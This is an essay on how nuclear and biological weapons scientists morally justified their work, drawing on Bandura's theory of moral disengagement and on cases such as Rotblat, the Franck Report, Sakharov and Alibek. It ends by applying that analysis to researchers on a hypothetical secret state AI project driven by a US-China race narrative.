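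The scientists may have avoided slurs because they were highly educated people speaking to an anthropologist, in which case the interviews may understate what they thought. Another possible reason is that physicists knew and respected colleagues on the other side, as the letter to Sagane shows.

Distance is probably more important. Bandura repeats an account in which a Nazi camp commandant said the guards degraded prisoners they were going to kill anyway because it made the work less distressing for the men who operated the gas chambers. Those men saw their victims every day. Bandura's opposite example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and rescued villagers from American soldiers. Thompson explained that the villagers had been looking at him for help and that he had a son at home about the same age as a boy he rescued. A warhead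 designer never meets his victims or has them look at him for help, so he has less need to think of them as subhuman.

Deterrence, the designers' main moral justification, also gives them a reason not to dehumanize the rival. It works only if the other side's leaders can understand a threat, care about their own survival or their country's, and control their forces. A designer could think of the Soviet leaders as cruel and calculating, and some people did, but if he thought of them as mindless savages, he would have had to doubt that his warheads could deter them. This may be why Gusterson's scientists questioned the rationality of countries that didn't yet have the bomb but rarely that of the Soviet Union.

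Schalk van Rensburg and Daan Goosen, a former director of the Roodeplaat laboratories, told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that South Africa's Project Coast had included research on a vaccine to reduce black women's fertility without their knowledge. Planning this would be hard without regarding black South Africans as less than fully human, although individual researchers may have told themselves something else. The intended victims were the government's own people, not the foreign forces in Angola whose weapons were supposed to justify the programme.

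### A survey interrupted by an attack

In 2001 the public health researcher Alfred McAlister, Bandura and Steven Owen were surveying American attitudes to military force by telephone. They called random numbers across the country, with extra samples from Texas and from the counties around Houston and Austin. They had finished about two-thirds of the interviews when terrorists attacked New York and Washington on 11 September. They stopped immediately and resumed two weeks later, which let them compare answers from before and after the attacks. They published the results in 2006.

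The questionnaire measured moral disengagement with 11 statements, including "in some countries the leaders and their followers are no better than animals". Agreement with that statement rose sharply after the attacks. More people also thought it right to attack another nation before it could attack the United States, and support for bombing Iraq rose. In the researchers' statistical model, the attacks increased support for force only by increasing moral disengagement, mostly through moral justification and dehumanization. *Moral Disengagement* calls the lack of any other link striking.

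As an invented example, suppose support for bombing rises from 40 to 60 per cent after an attack, but people with any given disengagement score are no more likely to support it than people with the same score were before the attack. The entire increase would then have come from more people having high scores.

The result for Iraq is more interesting than the result for Afghanistan, where the attackers' organization was based. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, so Americans had learned little that would justify bombing it. Yet their support for bombing it increased, which suggests that a threat from one enemy can make people readier to harm another. Alternatively, the attacks may have shown Americans how vulnerable their country was, and they may have sensibly become less willing to take chances with any hostile government. This would explain the increase in moral justification better than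 the increase in agreement that some foreigners are no better than animals.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the attacks from that of what politicians said about them. During the two-week pause, Americans heard a great deal about evil and war. *The Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in George W. Bush's "War on Terror" Rhetoric* (Cartledge, Bowman-Grieve and Palasinski, 2015) examines 19 of the president's speeches for Bandura's mechanisms. Officials who brief weapons scientists may likewise describe a threat and say how to respond to it at the same time.

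*Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003) used an online questionnaire that 4,817 people completed. Those who took it in the two months after the attacks rated themselves higher on seven strengths, including kindness, love and teamwork, than those who had taken it earlier. This suggests that Americans did not simply become more callous, though the respondents were volunteers describing themselves, and the ratings don't show whom they were kind to. People can become more generous to their own side and harsher to outsiders at the same time. In a weapons laboratory, the same threat could make colleagues more considerate of each other and less troubled about the people on the other side.

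### What the questionnaires count as disengagement

McAlister developed an earlier version of the questionnaire in 1998, when NATO was considering action against Yugoslavia and the United States against Iraq. He gave it to 128 secondary-school pupils in the United States and Finland. Those with higher disengagement scores were three to four times as likely to support military action. A later survey of students in 21 countries found that, in every country, those who supported their own nation's use of force had higher scores.

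These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because of how the items were worded. Pupils were scored as minimizing harm if they would support force when "killing of innocent people is avoided", and as displacing responsibility if they would support it when the United Nations asked for help. Someone who thinks that war should be lawful and should spare civilians would agree with both. *Moralizing Violence?*, which defends the just war tradition, criticizes Bandura's definitions of moral engagement and disengagement. It uses "prescriptive pacifism" to mean the view that states may use force only in strict self-defence or not at all. Someone who holds that view will see almost any argument for military action as an excuse.

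The dehumanization item read "foreign groups must be punished for beastly acts". "Beastly" is an insult, but the sentence condemns acts and calls for punishment, so it expresses blame at least as much as dehumanization. In a 2010 study of support for war, Lydia Eckstein Jackson and Lowell Gaertner combined the two as "dehumanizing-blaming victims". Weapons scientists often blame the rival but rarely dehumanize it, so the study's results can't show whether these scientists resemble the people surveyed.

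A similar gap appears in Boston University's *Why We Fight*, which reports the psychologist Kathleen Malley-Morrison's research. She imagines Americans saying that they are really afraid of terrorists and that, if keeping them out means torture, "I guess we have to do it". She explains that such people disengage by treating the terrorists as less than human. But the imagined Americans say only that they are afraid and have no choice, which is closer to blaming circumstances and to what weapons scientists usually say.

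### Which comes first

The 2001 survey measured moral disengagement and support for force in the same interview, with different people before and after the attacks, so it can't show which changed first in any one person. Fear may have made people excuse violence and then support it. They may equally have wanted to hit back and then found reasons. As Dahl and Waltzer describe moral disengagement theory, people first decide what they want to do and then persuade themselves that it is permissible. If so, support for bombing should have come first, and the survey researchers' model has the order backwards. Dahl and Waltzer themselves think moral reasoning is central to people's judgements and doesn't just follow them.

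An experiment by McAlister offers some evidence that changing people's reasons can change their support for military action. He divided 73 University of Texas students into two groups. One heard a short essay supporting morally disengaged ways of thinking about war, and the other heard one urging students to resist them. The students' disengagement scores and support for military action moved in the direction of the essay they had heard. Those who heard the second essay were also more likely to sign a letter thanking their congressman for voting against the bombing of Serbian cities. But the experiment took place within one class session, and the students could easily guess which answers each essay favoured.

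A larger attempt in 2004, during the American war in Iraq, put the questionnaire on a website. Visitors learned their scores and could then read statements by medical students who opposed war. About 6,000 people filled in the first questionnaire, but only a little over 300 completed the second. Those who completed both became more resistant to moral disengagement, but they had chosen to stay. Most of the other visitors, many of whom had come from pro-war blogs, reacted with hostility.

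Reichert's *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* reviewed 12 articles and found that moral disengagement was consistently associated with support for force. Reichert criticizes the research for relying too much on surveys and failing to control for other possible causes, so it mostly shows correlation. McAlister contributed to seven of the 12 articles, so much of the agreement comes from one researcher using similar questionnaires.

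Believing that one's nation is superior may matter more than being attached to it. In 2010 Bernhard Leidner and colleagues published three studies in which Americans and Britons read about the mistreatment of prisoners or civilians. People who glorified their country demanded less justice when its own soldiers were responsible, partly because they minimized the suffering of the victims' families and dehumanized the victims' group. People who were merely attached to their country did not. If this holds for weapons scientists, a designer who tells an interviewer that "we are the good guys" might be more likely to make excuses than one who is merely patriotic.

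None of these people had built a weapon. They were judging what soldiers should do, with no consequences for themselves, while Bandura's theory is mainly about how people judge their own conduct. The 2001 survey found more disengagement among men and among people with less education. Weapons scientists have mostly been highly educated men, so we can't tell from these averages whether a threat would affect them more or less than other people. They also live with the threat for decades, whereas the survey resumed two weeks after an attack.

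It is even harder to establish whether scientists at a weapons laboratory thought badly of the rival before they joined or only afterward. A physicist may join for the computers and the salary and later come to think badly of the rival, because his work makes more sense if the rival is dangerous. Another may join because the rival already frightens him. After ten years, they might give an interviewer the same answers.

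## When the mechanisms stopped working

Weapons scientists who stayed in their jobs can seldom tell an interviewer which of their reasons kept them there. Those who changed their minds are more informative because they may remember which reason stopped convincing them. Joseph Rotblat and Ken Alibek left their programmes. Andrei Sakharov and the Chicago scientists who protested in 1945 objected while still employed.

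### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to forget it, because he believed scientists shouldn't make such weapons. In August he showed his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, that Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the idea. Wertenstein said he wouldn't do such work himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and by the end of the year Rotblat was doing experiments for a bomb in Liverpool.

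Rotblat had reasoned that if Hitler got the bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he used this argument "to enable me to still my conscience". That is a frank description of moral justification, although the argument was also reasonable in 1939.

Joseph Rotblat worked on the bomb because he feared Germany might build one first, but he began to doubt this as soon as he reached Los Alamos in January 1944. The American project needed so much money and labour that he didn't think Germany could be doing the same in the middle of a war. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

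In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls hearing General Groves say over dinner in March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that this purpose betrayed an ally. He admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words. When he told Sherwin the story four years after the essay, he said Groves had described subduing the Russians as only one purpose of the project, which is much less shocking. Around the time of the dinner, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was warning Rotblat about a postwar nuclear arms race.

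Rotblat told Sherwin that he made up his mind in October 1944, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised Sherwin because the ALSOS mission found its main evidence later. The New York Review of Books also places Rotblat's decision after those findings. Rotblat may have misremembered the month, or Chadwick may have had an earlier source.

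Security officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back. He gave up weapons research and spent the rest of his academic career in medical physics.

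Rotblat first doubted the facts, then the purpose of the project, and left when someone confirmed his doubts about the facts. He rejected deterrence only later. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he calls his old argument for deterrence folly, because threats would not have deterred a man like Hitler.

### Protest in Chicago

According to The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, most of the work on the bomb had moved from Chicago to other sites by 1943, which left the Chicago scientists time to think about its use. On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Some of the Chicago scientists formed their own committee soon after they heard this, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Its chairman, James Franck,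 had been an officer in the German unit that released chlorine in the First World War, and had come to regret this deeply.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) explicitly gave up displacement of responsibility. The committee wrote that scientists had once been able to "disclaim direct responsibility" for the uses of their discoveries, but no longer could because nuclear weapons were so much more dangerous. They also wrote that the "compelling reason" for building the bomb so fast had been fear of Germany, which they felt "to the last day of the European war". By then their government had known for about six months that the Germans were years behind, but nobody had told the scientists, so they could hardly have reconsidered sooner.

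The Franck Report's case was mostly strategic. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons, and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible, it argued, the United States should delay the arms race and extend its lead. This second argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". The Soviet Union had already replaced Germany as the rival the scientists worried about, but now they used the rival as a reason for restraint. They may also have chosen arguments they thought officials would listen to.

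The army censor inked out a sentence in the Franck Report that expressed a more personal worry. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it from an original copy. The committee feared that other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein isn't certain of the word "nascent". This was the reverse of an advantageous comparison, because comparing their own side with the enemy made the scientists uneasy about it.

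None of this meant they regretted building the bomb. Glenn Seaborg, who served on Franck's committee, still defended building it decades later. He says in Academy of Achievement's *Glenn Seaborg* that young people who think it was a mistake didn't live through the time when he and his colleagues believed they were losing a race with Hitler.

Leo Szilard, another member, had changed his mind more. In January 1944 he urged the government to speed up work on the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he reasoned that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public wouldn't understand its power or make the sacrifices peace required. Edward Teller gave nearly the same reason in July 1945 for not signing Szilard's petition.

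By then Szilard was asking for a stand on moral grounds. In his 3 July version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed. He then softened it to win more support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, the signers said that attacking Japan with atomic bombs could not be justified, "at least not unless" it had refused surrender terms made public in detail. Seventy people signed this version, including laboratory assistants, a technician and the physicist Eugene Wigner.

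Szilard had told his colleagues that it was worth going on record "however small the chance" of changing anything, which answered those who thought protest was useless. He also argued that secrecy increased the scientists' responsibility, because they alone knew enough to form an opinion, while Teller concluded that secrecy reduced it.

Protesting harmed the scientists much less than leaving would have, but it may still have done them some harm. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they had left the project. The archivist Gene Dannen infers that the lists were for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. After the war Szilard failed to get a post at the new Argonne laboratory, largely because of Groves, and turned to biology. But Groves had distrusted him long before the petition, and in 1942 had drafted a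 letter proposing to intern him.

### What replaced the fear of Germany

In his 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany didn't leave. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and meant to debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought that ending the war with Japan quickly would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

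Only some of these reasons involve moral disengagement. The argument about American lives takes the form of an advantageous comparison, and leaving the decision to others looks like displacement of responsibility. Curiosity is just a motive. A physicist who admits that the project should stop but fears for his career hasn't excused himself, so he may keep working with a bad conscience.

In his interview with the National Security Archive, Rotblat added that Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war had changed many people's views. If he was right, attribution of blame helped replace the scientists' original justification, that the enemy might build the bomb. Japan had no bomb, but its bad conduct was now enough to justify the work. The purpose of the work also changed, from preventing the bomb's use to using it.

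Rotblat is a weak witness about his colleagues' consciences. He wrote forty years later, and he relied on earlier and much later conversations because he could not discuss the question with them once he had announced that he was leaving. He also knew more about the German project in 1944 than most of them did. Sherwin recalled Philip Morrison saying that he had still been looking for signs of a German project until quite late. Secrecy therefore kept the other scientists from learning both the news about Germany and that somebody had quit because of it.

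After Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone at Los Alamos knew that the original danger had passed. In a recollection included in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019), the physicist Robert Wilson remembered "a pretty intense discussion" of why they were continuing. He later wished he had walked away and couldn't understand why he hadn't, except that leaving "simply was not in the air". Richard Feynman told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of the German threat but that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated, a failure he thought was immoral.

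In Feynman's account, he was absorbed in making the bomb work, and nothing prompted him to blame himself. He offers no new excuse, so it may be a mistake to look for a replacement mechanism in everyone who stayed.

The four physicists on the government's advisory panel gave a new reason for using the bomb, which was that it could save American lives. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) called using it for this purpose an "obligation to our nation". They also noted that they were among the few citizens who had been able to think about these problems. Franck's committee had said much the same of itself and concluded that it had a duty to speak, but the panel disclaimed any special competence, even though it had just recommended military use.

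The panel and Franck's committee knew roughly the same facts about Germany and Japan. They disagreed partly in good faith, about whether a demonstration would work and what would best prevent another war. The panel's statement therefore shows what reason replaced the fear of Germany, but not that this reason was an excuse.

### Sakharov counts the victims

Sakharov's *Memoirs* describe a much slower change. In November 1955, a successful hydrogen bomb test killed a soldier and a small girl. At a banquet afterwards, Sakharov proposed a toast, hoping that their bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had commanded the test, replied with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. After this he found it harder to trust the people who would decide how to use them.

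In 1957 Andrei Sakharov estimated that fallout from nuclear testing would eventually kill about 10,000 people for each megaton exploded. He assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk, and he counted everyone who would be exposed over thousands of years. By this estimate, the roughly 50 megatons already tested would kill about half a million people.

Sakharov did the multiplication that Teller and Latter left out. His assumption about tiny doses was open to dispute, but once he accepted it, he could no longer think of testing as harmless, even though he could not name any of the victims. His reaction counts against the view that distant harm has little effect on conscience. The number may have moved him because he had calculated it himself and had helped to make the bombs.

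Sakharov argued against further nuclear tests, and in 1961 he sent Nikita Khrushchev a note opposing the end of a test moratorium. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of guests at a dinner and told him to leave politics to politicians. Sakharov then went back to work on the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

Afterwards Sakharov thought of putting a huge warhead on a torpedo that could destroy an enemy port. He mentioned it to Rear Admiral Pyotr Fomin, who was disgusted at the idea of such slaughter, and Sakharov felt ashamed and dropped it. He had grieved for years over deaths from fallout, but he did not think about the people in the port until Fomin reacted. He considered the deaths from testing certain, but still believed that deterrence would prevent deaths in a nuclear war, so his worry about fallout had left his main justification for the weapons intact.

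In 1962 Andrei Sakharov tried to stop the second of two tests of nearly the same bomb design, because he thought it would kill people for no military purpose. He failed, and later recalled putting his head on his desk and weeping. He was proud of his part in promoting the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The government removed him from secret work in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom was published abroad, and exiled him to Gorky in 1980.

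### Alibek looks for the American programme

Alibek, who had trained as a military doctor, writes in *Biohazard* that a KGB officer explained the 1972 treaty to him early in his career and said the Americans had signed it too but were cheating. Alibek believed this, so he could think of the Soviet programme as a defence against people who had broken their word. The United States had publicly ended its own programme in 1969, but his superiors treated the announcement as a trick.

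In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at a Biopreparat laboratory, accidentally infected himself with the Marburg virus and died. The virus recovered from his body proved more dangerous than the original, and the programme adopted it as a weapon. Alibek knew exactly what the disease had done to his colleague, but he kept working for more than three years afterwards.

In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American programme. He found old weapons buildings abandoned or converted to other uses. The visitors insisted on looking inside one suspicious structure, which held road salt. He concluded there was no American programme. By his account, military officials at home still wanted the delegation to report that it had found one.

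He resigned early in 1992 and moved to the United States later that year. Many former colleagues regarded him as a traitor. The officials who wanted a different report could keep their old justification, because no inspection can rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere.

Alibek's story is neat, and he told it to Americans who had reason to like it. The Soviet Union also dissolved in the month of his visit, so as a Kazakh officer he might have left the programme even if he had never seen the salt. Still, the inspection let him check for himself the exact claim on which he said his work had depended, whereas Rotblat had to wait for somebody else's intelligence.

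### Bandura on moral courage

Bandura thinks moral courage is largely a refusal to use the mechanisms of moral disengagement. Courageous people take personal responsibility for what they do, refuse to let worthy ends justify destructive means, and see the people they might harm as fellow human beings. They also accept severe consequences for themselves. Besides Hugh Thompson, the pilot at My Lai, he cites people who hid Jews from the Nazis, often for long periods and at the risk of their lives. These rescuers saw what they did as an ordinary duty, and their sense of duty grew as they came to know the people they were hiding.

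Personal responsibility is the explanation that fits the scientists best. Rotblat told Sherwin that he may have felt more responsible than colleagues who had been recruited, because he had started the work in England. Szilard had helped to start it in America, where he, Wigner and Teller lobbied the government in 1939. People presumably find it harder to feel like a small part of something they started. But Teller, unlike Szilard and Wigner, didn't sign the petition, so responsibility can't be the whole explanation.

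The scientists are much weaker examples of refusing to let ends excuse means. Rotblat accepted a terrible means while he believed in the end, and left when the end disappeared. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and couldn't guarantee he wouldn't do the same again. Szilard came close to that refusal on 3 July, but two weeks later he circulated a text that allowed the bombing under certain conditions. Sakharov never entirely gave up the argument from balance, and Alibek's objection, as he tells it, began with a false claim about the Americans.

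Seeing victims as people mattered in some cases. Rotblat was shocked by Groves's remark because he thought of the Russians as allies dying for a common cause. But Alibek's experience shows that a scientist can know a victim by name and keep working. Thompson and the rescuers also had people in front of them to save, whereas a scientist who resigns can't point to anyone he has rescued.

Bandura's account therefore describes people who act against a wrong they can see, but these scientists mostly reacted to a change in the facts. They weren't necessarily less brave, and Sakharov suffered more than most. Their reaction suggests that a scientist who justifies his work by a rival's programme may reconsider if someone credible tells him the programme doesn't exist, though he may also do nothing, as Feynman and Wilson did.

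### Changes of mind that left no record

A handful of cases can't establish how often this happens, and these are known because the people involved spoke or wrote about them. Editors are more likely to want the story of a scientist who left a laboratory over his doubts than of one who had the same doubts and got over them, and secrecy rules may keep the second scientist from telling his.

Even Rotblat's story nearly went unrecorded. For decades he didn't want to talk about his departure, and he told Sherwin that he wrote the 1985 essay only after John Holdren, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pressed him to. In *Retrospective*, an obituary for the journal *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. He is certainly the only one widely known to have done so. But he told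 his colleagues in 1944 that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and anyone else who left for moral reasons could have given an equally ordinary explanation and never corrected it.

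## What a rival threat would supply to researchers on a secret state AI project

As of November 2026, no government appears to have confirmed that it runs a secret state AI project. Nobody can interview the researchers on such a project, so how they would justify it has to be inferred from weapons scientists and from people who build AI at companies. But some of what their employers would tell them is already public, because American officials have spent two years comparing AI to the atomic bomb.

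### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

The comparison became a formal proposal in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). AGI means AI at least as good as people at every intellectual task. The commission wanted long-term contracts with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies, and a defence priority rating for the supplies the project would need. It didn't ask for secrecy, and its list offers no evidence that China has a similar programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover".

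Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, took up the phrase in February 2025. Grover (2025) reports that he praised the Manhattan Project for ending the war early and saving American lives, then called AI the second Manhattan Project. At Los Alamos and Sandia, where Rosenthal had done her interviews, he said the country was "again calling on the brilliant minds of our great nation", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership* (2025). According to the department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, he repeated the comparison at Oak Ridge, at the launch of a joint session for more than 1,000 department scientists and OpenAI employees. A government staffing a secret project would probably recruit from both groups.

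So far people have used the phrase "Manhattan Project" for AI to convey urgency more than secrecy. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a public programme to speed up science with AI. In the order, he called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The order set no defined budget, according to Scientific American. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force coordinates policy and is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

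Private companies still build the leading American AI systems. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the crucial difference from the atomic bomb project, which the government started and oversaw. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses government stakes only as a possibility, and Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) was still demanding nationalization in November.

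### Three questions about each mechanism

In Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Clayton gives a short version of the rival-threat narrative. He says that "the risk of not being first is high", that coming second would increase the dangers, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the government deal with them. A researcher who accepts this has an advantageous comparison (an adversary's winning would be worse) and a moral justification (the work protects Americans). He needs only one more step to say that the adversary left his country no choice. But Clayton's argument doesn't address who would answer for an accident, how bad it could be, or what to call it.

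The table shows, for each of the eight mechanisms, whether the excuse is already part of the narrative, whether it would still work without a rival, and whether an insider could check it. The answers are inferences, and nobody has measured them. The excuses that a rival supplies most directly are listed first.

| Mechanism | Is the excuse part of the narrative? | Would it survive without a rival? | Could an insider check it? |
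|---|---|---|---|
| Advantageous comparison | Yes: "It would be worse if they had it" | Only if he finds another worse alternative, such as a careless company | Partly: intelligence may show the rival's progress, but not what it would do after winning |
| Moral justification | Yes: "We are protecting the country" | Partly: he could still hope to cure diseases | Partly: he may learn whether the threat is real, but not whether winning would bring safety |
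| Attribution of blame | Nearly: "They left us no choice" | Only if he blames circumstances or competitors instead | Partly: dates and offers of restraint are evidence, if he can see them |
| Displacement of responsibility | No, but a threat gives him a reason to defer to officials | Yes | Yes: he can ask who decides and what they know about the risks |
| Distortion of consequences | No, but a threat draws attention to the harm the rival might do | Yes | Partly: he needs test results from the whole project |
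| Diffusion of responsibility | No | Yes, wherever many people divide the work | Yes in principle, but compartmentalization may prevent it |
| Euphemistic labeling | No | Yes | Yes: he can restate the term in plain words |
| Dehumanization | No | Yes, if he already despises the victims | Yes, by getting to know them, though security rules may discourage it |

A secret AI project may need a rival less for moral justification than for comparison with someone worse. Preventing war was the standard justification at Livermore, but an AI researcher who hopes to cure cancer would still have a worthy goal without a rival. He would find the comparison harder to keep, because there may be nobody worse who could win the race. He could worry about a careless company instead, but a government can regulate a company, so this is a weaker reason for a secret project.

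The narrative makes it easy to blame the rival, but a researcher has less use for that until something goes wrong. Harold Agnew's remark that the Japanese deserved the bomb came sixty years after Hiroshima. Before any accident, a researcher would more likely blame the rival for a shortcut, such as by saying that China wouldn't wait for another month of safety tests.

A rival also makes it more defensible for a researcher to displace responsibility onto officials. They may have seen intelligence that he hasn't, so he has a good reason to accept their judgement of how far the rival has got. He has much less reason to defer to them about whether his own system is safe, because he may know more about that than they do.

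Both the rival threat and ordinary work would distort the researchers' sense of the harm their project could do. A team that gets a monthly briefing on the rival's progress, but none on its own near-accidents, will find it easier to picture the damage the rival could do than the damage it could do itself. Even without those briefings, its members would spend their days looking at test scores and rarely see anyone a failure might hurt.

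A rival adds to diffusion of responsibility and euphemism indirectly, by giving the government a reason for secrecy, but companies keep secrets too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that the companies that supply parts of an AI system withhold what they know about its risks, most likely for commercial reasons. The government can also impose vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The new term makes the technology sound more powerful rather than less harmful, so it isn't a euphemism. Euphemisms are more likely to come from engineers, who might write "out-of-scope action" when a system has broken into somebody's computer.

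A rival threat would contribute least to dehumanization, because AI researchers, like warhead designers, never meet the people they might harm. They also have to think of the rival's engineers as able and determined, or they would have no reason to fear losing the race. A deadly attack could change this, since more Americans agreed after the attacks of September 2001 that some foreigners were no better than animals.

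### How AI developers assign responsibility

Interviews with AI developers support the lower part of this ranking, because the developers divided or passed on responsibility while making ordinary products, with no hostile state to cite as a reason. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 article in *Big Data & Society* about the AI "supply chain", in which different teams and companies make components that others combine. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Someone who writes face-matching software might test it carefully but never consider how police will use it.

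This is diffusion of responsibility, but the engineers needn't have been avoiding self-blame. Software teams build in components because nobody can write a large system alone, and it is sensible for each team to concentrate on its own part. But when a harm comes from the way the parts work together, each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes as a "nobody's fault" environment.

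Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) were committed to preventing harm, which they thought of mostly as physical, but they placed the main responsibility on their users. One developer who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, which suggests that developers who can picture an injured person find it harder to pass the responsibility on.

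A soldier who displaces responsibility usually assigns it to his superiors, whereas these developers assigned it to their customers. On a secret state AI project, the government would be both the customer and the superior. A researcher who moved there from a company could therefore keep holding the user responsible, since the user would now be the government.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organization that was trying to introduce "responsible AI", a set of procedures for finding and preventing harm. They watched meetings and working sessions in 2023, took notes on about 22 hours of them, and formally interviewed five people. Many of the data scientists thought the procedures were irrelevant to their work. One skipped a form's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another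 said she would use the templates only if the organization made her.

To get such people's attention, the researchers then used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it, and he gets trapped inside. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

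This result suggests that many of the practitioners had not thought about the harm. If they had been working hard to avoid the subject, one story would probably have had less effect. But the study measured how they completed an exercise, not whether they later built anything differently. It also involved fairly ordinary products, whereas a researcher who has joined a secret project to build the world's most powerful AI has presumably heard that it might be dangerous.

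None of this research shows whether the developers would otherwise have blamed themselves. A data scientist who ignores a form because she thinks her model is harmless may be right about the model.

### What an insider could check

The narrative depends heavily on the claim that the rival is close to success. In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, citing the New Yorker). The officials looked into it and found no evidence of such a project, and one of them called the claim a sales pitch.

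The officials could investigate the claim because they had access to intelligence. A programmer who had joined OpenAI because of it would have had to take it on trust. On a secret state AI project, a programmer's employer would control both the intelligence and his access to it.

American technology companies also had an interest in the story of a rival threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The companies later used the race to argue against regulation and for military contracts, though the article allows that some advocates sincerely believed in the danger. Someone who profits from a warning may still be right, but the profit is a reason to ask for independent evidence.

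Part of the claim is now easy to check. Chinese companies have released increasingly competitive systems, according to Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power*. An American researcher can try some of these systems and see that the companies are serious competitors. But he can't learn from this whether the Chinese government is running a secret programme, what it wants from one, or whether it would stop if the United States did. Alibek could inspect Fort Detrick, but a data centre that is training a secret system may look much like one that runs a shopping site when seen from outside.

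A secret project might also make the claim of a rival programme true. Gulf News describes America and China as each reasoning that it can't slow down because the other might get ahead. If Chinese officials learned of an American project, they would have better grounds for starting their own, and American researchers could then cite the Chinese project to justify theirs. A researcher who checked only whether the rival had a programme, and not when or why it began, would conclude that he had been right all along.

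### Where AI differs from a bomb

A warhead kills people when it works as intended, but many AI researchers worry more about a system that does something its designers didn't intend. A researcher can therefore say truthfully that he never meant any harm. That excuse is weaker than it seems, because an engineer who knows that a bridge might collapse is responsible for that risk even if he means well.

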